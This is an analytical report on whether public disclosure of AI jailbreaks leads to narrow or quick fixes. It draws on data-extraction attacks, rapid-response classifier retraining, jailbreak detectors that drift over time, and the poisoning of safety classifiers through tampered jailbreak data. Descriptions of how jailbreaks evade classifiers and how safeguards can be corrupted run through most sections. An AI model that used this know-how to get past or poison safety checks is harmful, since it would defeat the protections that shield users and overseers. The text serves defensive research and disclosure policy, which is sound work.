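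Neither filter removed what the model had memorised. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that a 2025 version of the original research describes a second way to extract training data, by training the model further. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that memorised text can also be extracted from some of Meta's open chat models, although in an experiment on one of them the attack succeeded only 3% to 5% of the time, depending on the measure. Because these are another company's models, the result shows that the weakness is common but not how well OpenAI's filters work.

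This case fits the critics' description of a narrow fix, but it is poor evidence that publicity causes narrow fixes. OpenAI built the first filter after a private report, almost three months before the public would hear of the attack, and extended it after another private report. The company knew that the researchers intended to publish, which is a form of pressure. But the researchers' explanation, that people reach for the smallest change that works, applies just as well when there is no public attention.

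Publication helped expose the first filter's limits, because Breitenbach and Wood built on the paper when they looked for a variant. They had found a related problem in April 2023, when similar prompts made OpenAI's models ignore instructions and produce nonsense. Dropbox described this publicly that summer. The filter OpenAI introduced around the time of the November paper was the first safeguard against such prompts that the two engineers observed. OpenAI therefore seems to have left a publicly known technique unblocked for months, then acted when somebody showed that it could reveal personal data. A company that ranked jailbreaks by harm would do the same, although the second group's publication deadline may also have prompted the fix.

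Despite the publicity, the fix did not necessarily reach every product that used the same technology. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a test of the prompt on GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's cloud service after the paper came out. The prompt still produced random text, but The Decoder couldn't confirm that it came from the training data. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, later tested a range of AI products and found one that was still vulnerable to this kind of attack.

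### What a developer can learn from one example

A quick repair doesn't have to be a narrow one. Peng and colleagues tested how much protection a developer could get from seeing a single example of an attack:

1. They took six published jailbreaking strategies and used each one on a set of harmful requests.
2. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each strategy, or in the hardest test only one.
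3. They had a language model write imitations of each example that kept its style but asked for something else harmful. They made 1,000 attempts at this for each strategy and called the process "proliferation".
4. They used the examples, the imitations and a set of harmless requests to build five different defences. The most successful was a safety classifier retrained on all this material.
5. They attacked the defended models with new harmful requests and counted how many attacks succeeded.

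The last step had two versions. In the "in-distribution" test, the attacks used strategies that the defence had seen. In the "out-of-distribution" test, they used altered versions that it had not seen, such as hiding requests in a different kind of code. After seeing one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier reduced the success rate of the familiar attacks by a factor of more than 240 (99.6%) and that of the altered attacks by a factor of more than 15 (93.6%).

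The "out-of-distribution" attacks were all variants of strategies the classifier had already seen, so the experiment shows how well a fix works against attackers who adapt a known jailbreak. It doesn't show how well the classifier would work against a completely new kind of jailbreak. The result is still good evidence that a single public example can be enough to fix a whole class of jailbreaks, if the class is one strategy and its close variants.

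One of the other four defences resembled a blocklist. A language model wrote text patterns that matched the examples, and the system rejected any prompt that fitted one. After one example, this reduced the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effectiveness on altered attacks than the retrained classifier did, although both defences started from the same example. Limited knowledge of an attack therefore doesn't always explain why a developer's fix is narrow.

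The full set of imitations cut the success rate of attacks against the retrained classifier from 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over familiar and altered attacks. The imitations helped the pattern-matching defence less, roughly halving the success rate against it. Developers can therefore make a fix block more attacks by spending more on computing power, which is often easier to find at short notice than skilled staff.

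The retrained classifier also refused few additional harmless requests, unlike the one Anthropic trained for Fable 5, which raised more false alarms on coding work. Part of this success may be specific to the test, because Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on ordinary conversations from WildChat and measured refusals on the same collection, which they acknowledge probably helped. Ordinary conversations are also easier to tell apart from attacks than a programmer's request to repair insecure code is.

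Even a large reduction in a jailbreak's success rate may not stop a persistent attacker. Suppose a jailbreak works 60% of the time before a fix. A fifteenfold reduction leaves 4%, and someone who makes 50 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A 240-fold reduction leaves 0.25% and lowers that chance to 12%. Willison made a similar point about defences against prompt injection, writing that 99% is "a failing grade" in application security. The developer can reduce the risk further by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier, so that few people get 50 attempts.

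### Later tests of quick retraining

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how long a fix lasts. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later, because people had moved on to new ones.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications of recent prompts as the correct answers, so nobody had to label anything after the first month. This cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms held to one in a thousand harmless requests. The method works because most universal jailbreaks evolve gradually, so the detector can recognise a new version by its resemblance to the last. It fails on a wholly new attack, which the detector may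 label harmless and then learn to ignore.

Piet and colleagues built a second tool to catch new attacks. It extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt, combines it with known harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers them. The tool missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the detector did, and raised more false alarms, but it caught some new kinds that the detector had missed. A developer could use it to test silly viral prompts automatically.

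These results mostly concern popular jailbreaks. Many of the examples came from a website where users voted on which prompts worked, and the researchers sampled them in proportion to their votes. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get around it. The study therefore shows that a developer can keep up with what the public is sharing without much labour, but not that the same routine would stop a state team with its own methods.

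*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a similar contrast between attacks a defence has seen and attacks it hasn't. Existing safety classifiers stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks of kinds missing from their training. The paper's own system recognised 96% of such jailbreaks as unfamiliar and, after a median of two updates, blocked all the attacks in the test. Fixes can therefore cover a wide range of attacks once a developer has examples, which is as good an argument for paying people to supply private jailbreaks as it is for collecting public ones quickly.

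Quick retraining also creates a new weakness. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that someone who got tampered jailbreaks into the training process could corrupt the resulting classifier. With 1% of the training data affected, the classifier could wrongly block up to 100% of harmless requests of a chosen kind, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a chosen cue. They report that Anthropic's safeguards for its more dangerous models use the Rapid Response method, but they tested one of Meta's open classifiers, so the attack might not work on Anthropic's.

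A developer that retrains on whatever jailbreaks people are posting lets strangers write some of its training data. An attacker could publish an eye-catching jailbreak hoping the company will rush to train on it. Staff can inspect new examples before using them, but they are more likely to skip that step when reporters are asking why the prompt still works.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that a set of jailbreak attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across all the systems it tested. But three models, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to the attacks than to the same kinds of request asked plainly. Their developers may have trained them to recognise jailbreaks without making them as good at recognising harmful requests, which would be a narrow fix on a large scale. The attacks may also have simply confused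 the models, and the overall percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

Software companies have faced public pressure over security flaws for long enough that researchers have measured how it affects the speed of fixes. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, which receives reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs. It found that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. A journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, followed in 2010.

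An increase of 137% means companies became about 2.4 times as likely to act. For example, if a company had a 10% chance of patching an undisclosed flaw in a given week, disclosure would raise that to about 24%. Companies also patched severe flaws faster, so publicity wasn't the only influence.

Shape of Code (2016), a blog, later plotted the study's data, which covered 2001 to 2003, and presented the result as a challenge to the popular belief that disclosure speeds up patches. The plot compared how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws went unpatched. A simple comparison like this can mislead if the two groups contain different kinds of flaw. Suppose disclosure shortens every repair by a quarter, but researchers report most severe flaws privately:

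| | Reported privately | Disclosed publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Days to patch a severe flaw | 40 | 30 |
| Days to patch a minor flaw | 120 | 90 |
| Share of flaws that are severe | 80% | 20% |
| Average days to patch | 56 | 78 |

In this invented example, publicly disclosed flaws take longer to fix on average even though disclosure speeds up every repair. Comparing viral jailbreaks with privately reported ones can mislead in the same way. If a company fixes the private ones faster, that may only be because they are more dangerous.

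More recent evidence comes from Android phones. Android is based on Linux, and a Linux fix has to pass through several versions of the software before it reaches a phone. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) identified 17 Linux flaws that AI agents could exploit on Android and tracked how long the fixes took to reach Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. They counted each flaw on each phone as a separate case. Eight cases were fixed during the study, a median of 181 days after Linux developers published the fix.

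Three of those eight cases involved publicized flaws. Their fixes reached the phones a median of 96 days after Google had a corrected version of the relevant software available, compared with 161 days for the other five. Shehada and Qian consider this consistent with publicity helping, but they don't attribute the difference to publicity alone, because the phones also used different versions of the software and other cases were still unpatched.

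Their caution is justified. The three publicised cases involve only two flaws, one of which affected both phones. Nine other cases had no fix when the study ended, though some of those flaws had also been publicised. One was still open 44 days after somebody published a working attack on the Pixel 10 Pro. Comparing only the repaired cases leaves out the publicised flaws that stayed open, so it may make publicity look more effective than it is. Even in the faster group, one flaw stayed open on the phones for 62 days after a public account of how to exploit it on Android.

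The Android delays also came mostly from delivering repairs that already existed. Developers that host their own AI models mostly avoid this delay, and OpenAI extended its filter within five days of the Dropbox report. Publicity could lead these developers to act sooner and build a fix faster, but it could save far less time on delivery.

Neither software study measured how much each patch covered. A company might respond to public pressure by releasing a worse patch sooner, which would appear as an improvement in these figures. The figures support the claim that disclosure makes companies release patches faster, but they can't show whether it makes those patches narrower.

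Shehada and Qian suggest that some fixes were slow because nobody had marked them as urgent. Google's monthly security bulletins had listed only three of the 17 flaws. A reliable severity rating might therefore partly replace publicity as a way to speed up fixes. The two researchers also argue that companies can find the dangerous flaws through automated testing, without waiting for a famous attack.

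### What happens to quiet reports

If companies ignored every private report, critics would have little reason to object to finders who go public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearest example of neglect is from October 2025, when Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI gives for problems with its models and received an automated reply. The company may have fixed the jailbreak without telling him, but he had no way to know whether anyone had read the report.

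OpenAI's response to Dropbox shows that a private report can work well without publicity. OpenAI confirmed the Dropbox engineers' findings, fixed the main problem within days and let them publish before the agreed 90 days were over. But who sends the report matters. Dropbox was a business customer that used OpenAI's models in its own products, so its report may have received more attention than a stranger's. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has personal contacts at several developers, and he and Barton-Cooper say that contacting the right staff personally has been necessary to get findings noticed.

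Google also lets users report harmful answers by giving them a thumbs-down and labeling them unsafe, or by filing a legal complaint. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found that they could describe the answers a jailbreak had produced but not the jailbreak. They received no acknowledgement of the thumbs-down, and Google warns on the complaint form that filing it doesn't guarantee any action. Someone who had found a universal jailbreak could report many bad answers without ever telling Google that the same technique produced them. Google would then find it easier to block those answers than to stop the technique from working.

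An intermediary could help private reports get some of the response that public ones get. Arora and colleagues found that companies responded faster to software flaws that CERT/CC had handled, and suggested that its close contacts with companies and its analysis of each flaw might explain the difference. This gives some support to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal for an independent clearinghouse, although CERT/CC may have handled the flaws that companies were already more willing to fix. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but developers can still choose not to respond.

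### Whether pressure adds work or moves it

Public pressure could make a company hire or borrow more people to work on safeguards, or it could move the same people from one jailbreak to another. Which of these happens matters more than how trivial the famous jailbreak is. Suppose nobody would fix the obscene verse prompt, where a day's work prevented 900 dollars of harm, without press coverage. If the company borrows an engineer from its advertising team for the day, the public is 900 dollars better off. If it takes her from the ransomware fix, the delay costs the public 7,200 dollars, for a net loss of 6,300 dollars. Over many such days, the pressure does more good than harm only if less than an eighth of the time comes from work as valuable as the ransomware fix.

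Automation reduces the loss from diverting work to a publicized jailbreak. If retraining a classifier on the verse prompt took one hour of an eight-hour day, taking that hour from the ransomware work would cost 900 dollars, which equals the losses the fix would prevent. Piet and colleagues' weekly retraining needed no new human labels. A company that has built such a system can satisfy the public without giving up much other work, while one that handles each jailbreak by hand has to choose between the two.

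Anthropic's two reporting programmes, one of which it opened after the Fable 5 suspension, are a rare chance to see what pressure changed and what it left alone. This table compares them, using Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account:

| | Weapons jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | People whom Anthropic has accepted | Anyone |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | Not required |
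| Publishing the findings | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
| Warning other affected companies | Legally unclear | Explicitly allowed |
| Payment | Bounties | None |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, but Anthropic may also have a safety reason for more secrecy about weapons. After a model reveals a software flaw, a company can still repair it, whereas nobody can recall instructions for making a pathogen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy can prevent harm before a fix, but they object that the agreements still cover even a general description of the finding after the danger has passed.

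The comparison somewhat supports the view that pressure leads to additional work. Anthropic created a new channel, and there is no sign that it cut back the weapons programme to do so. But the people who set up the cyber programme might otherwise have improved the weapons one, and then the pressure would have diverted their effort from a more dangerous subject. An outsider can't tell from the two programmes whether this happened.

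Google excludes jailbreaks from its reporting programme because, it says, fixing them takes long-term work. If Google is right, demanding a fix for one jailbreak within days has another drawback, because it will either produce a superficial repair or interrupt the long projects that would have solved the problem properly.

The Rapid Response experiment supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply that a few examples can be enough. But both sides could be right about different parts of the problem. OpenAI extended its filter against the Dropbox variant within days, while models still tended to memorise training data years later. Google's argument explains why a jailbreak report might not lead to a complete solution, but it is a weak reason to refuse the report, because the staff doing the long-term work would also benefit from knowing which techniques succeed.

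None of these studies measured what other work engineers put off to make a fix. Arora and colleagues recorded when companies released patches, Shehada and Qian recorded when fixes reached phones, and Peng and colleagues tested defences in a laboratory, with no backlog of other jailbreaks to fix. It is plausible that public jailbreaks crowd out more important repairs on any team with more reports than it can handle, but this claim is based only on reasoning about limited staff time.

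A developer could test the claim with records it probably already keeps. It could group privately reported jailbreaks by severity and compare how long it took to fix those that arrived just before or during a public uproar with those that arrived in quiet months. If equally severe jailbreaks usually took 9 days to fix in quiet months and 14 around an uproar, the famous jailbreak probably delayed the fixes. The developer would also need to check how many reports came in, because a viral jailbreak may inspire more people to look for others, and a longer queue would slow fixes even if the developer hadn't changed which reports it handled first.
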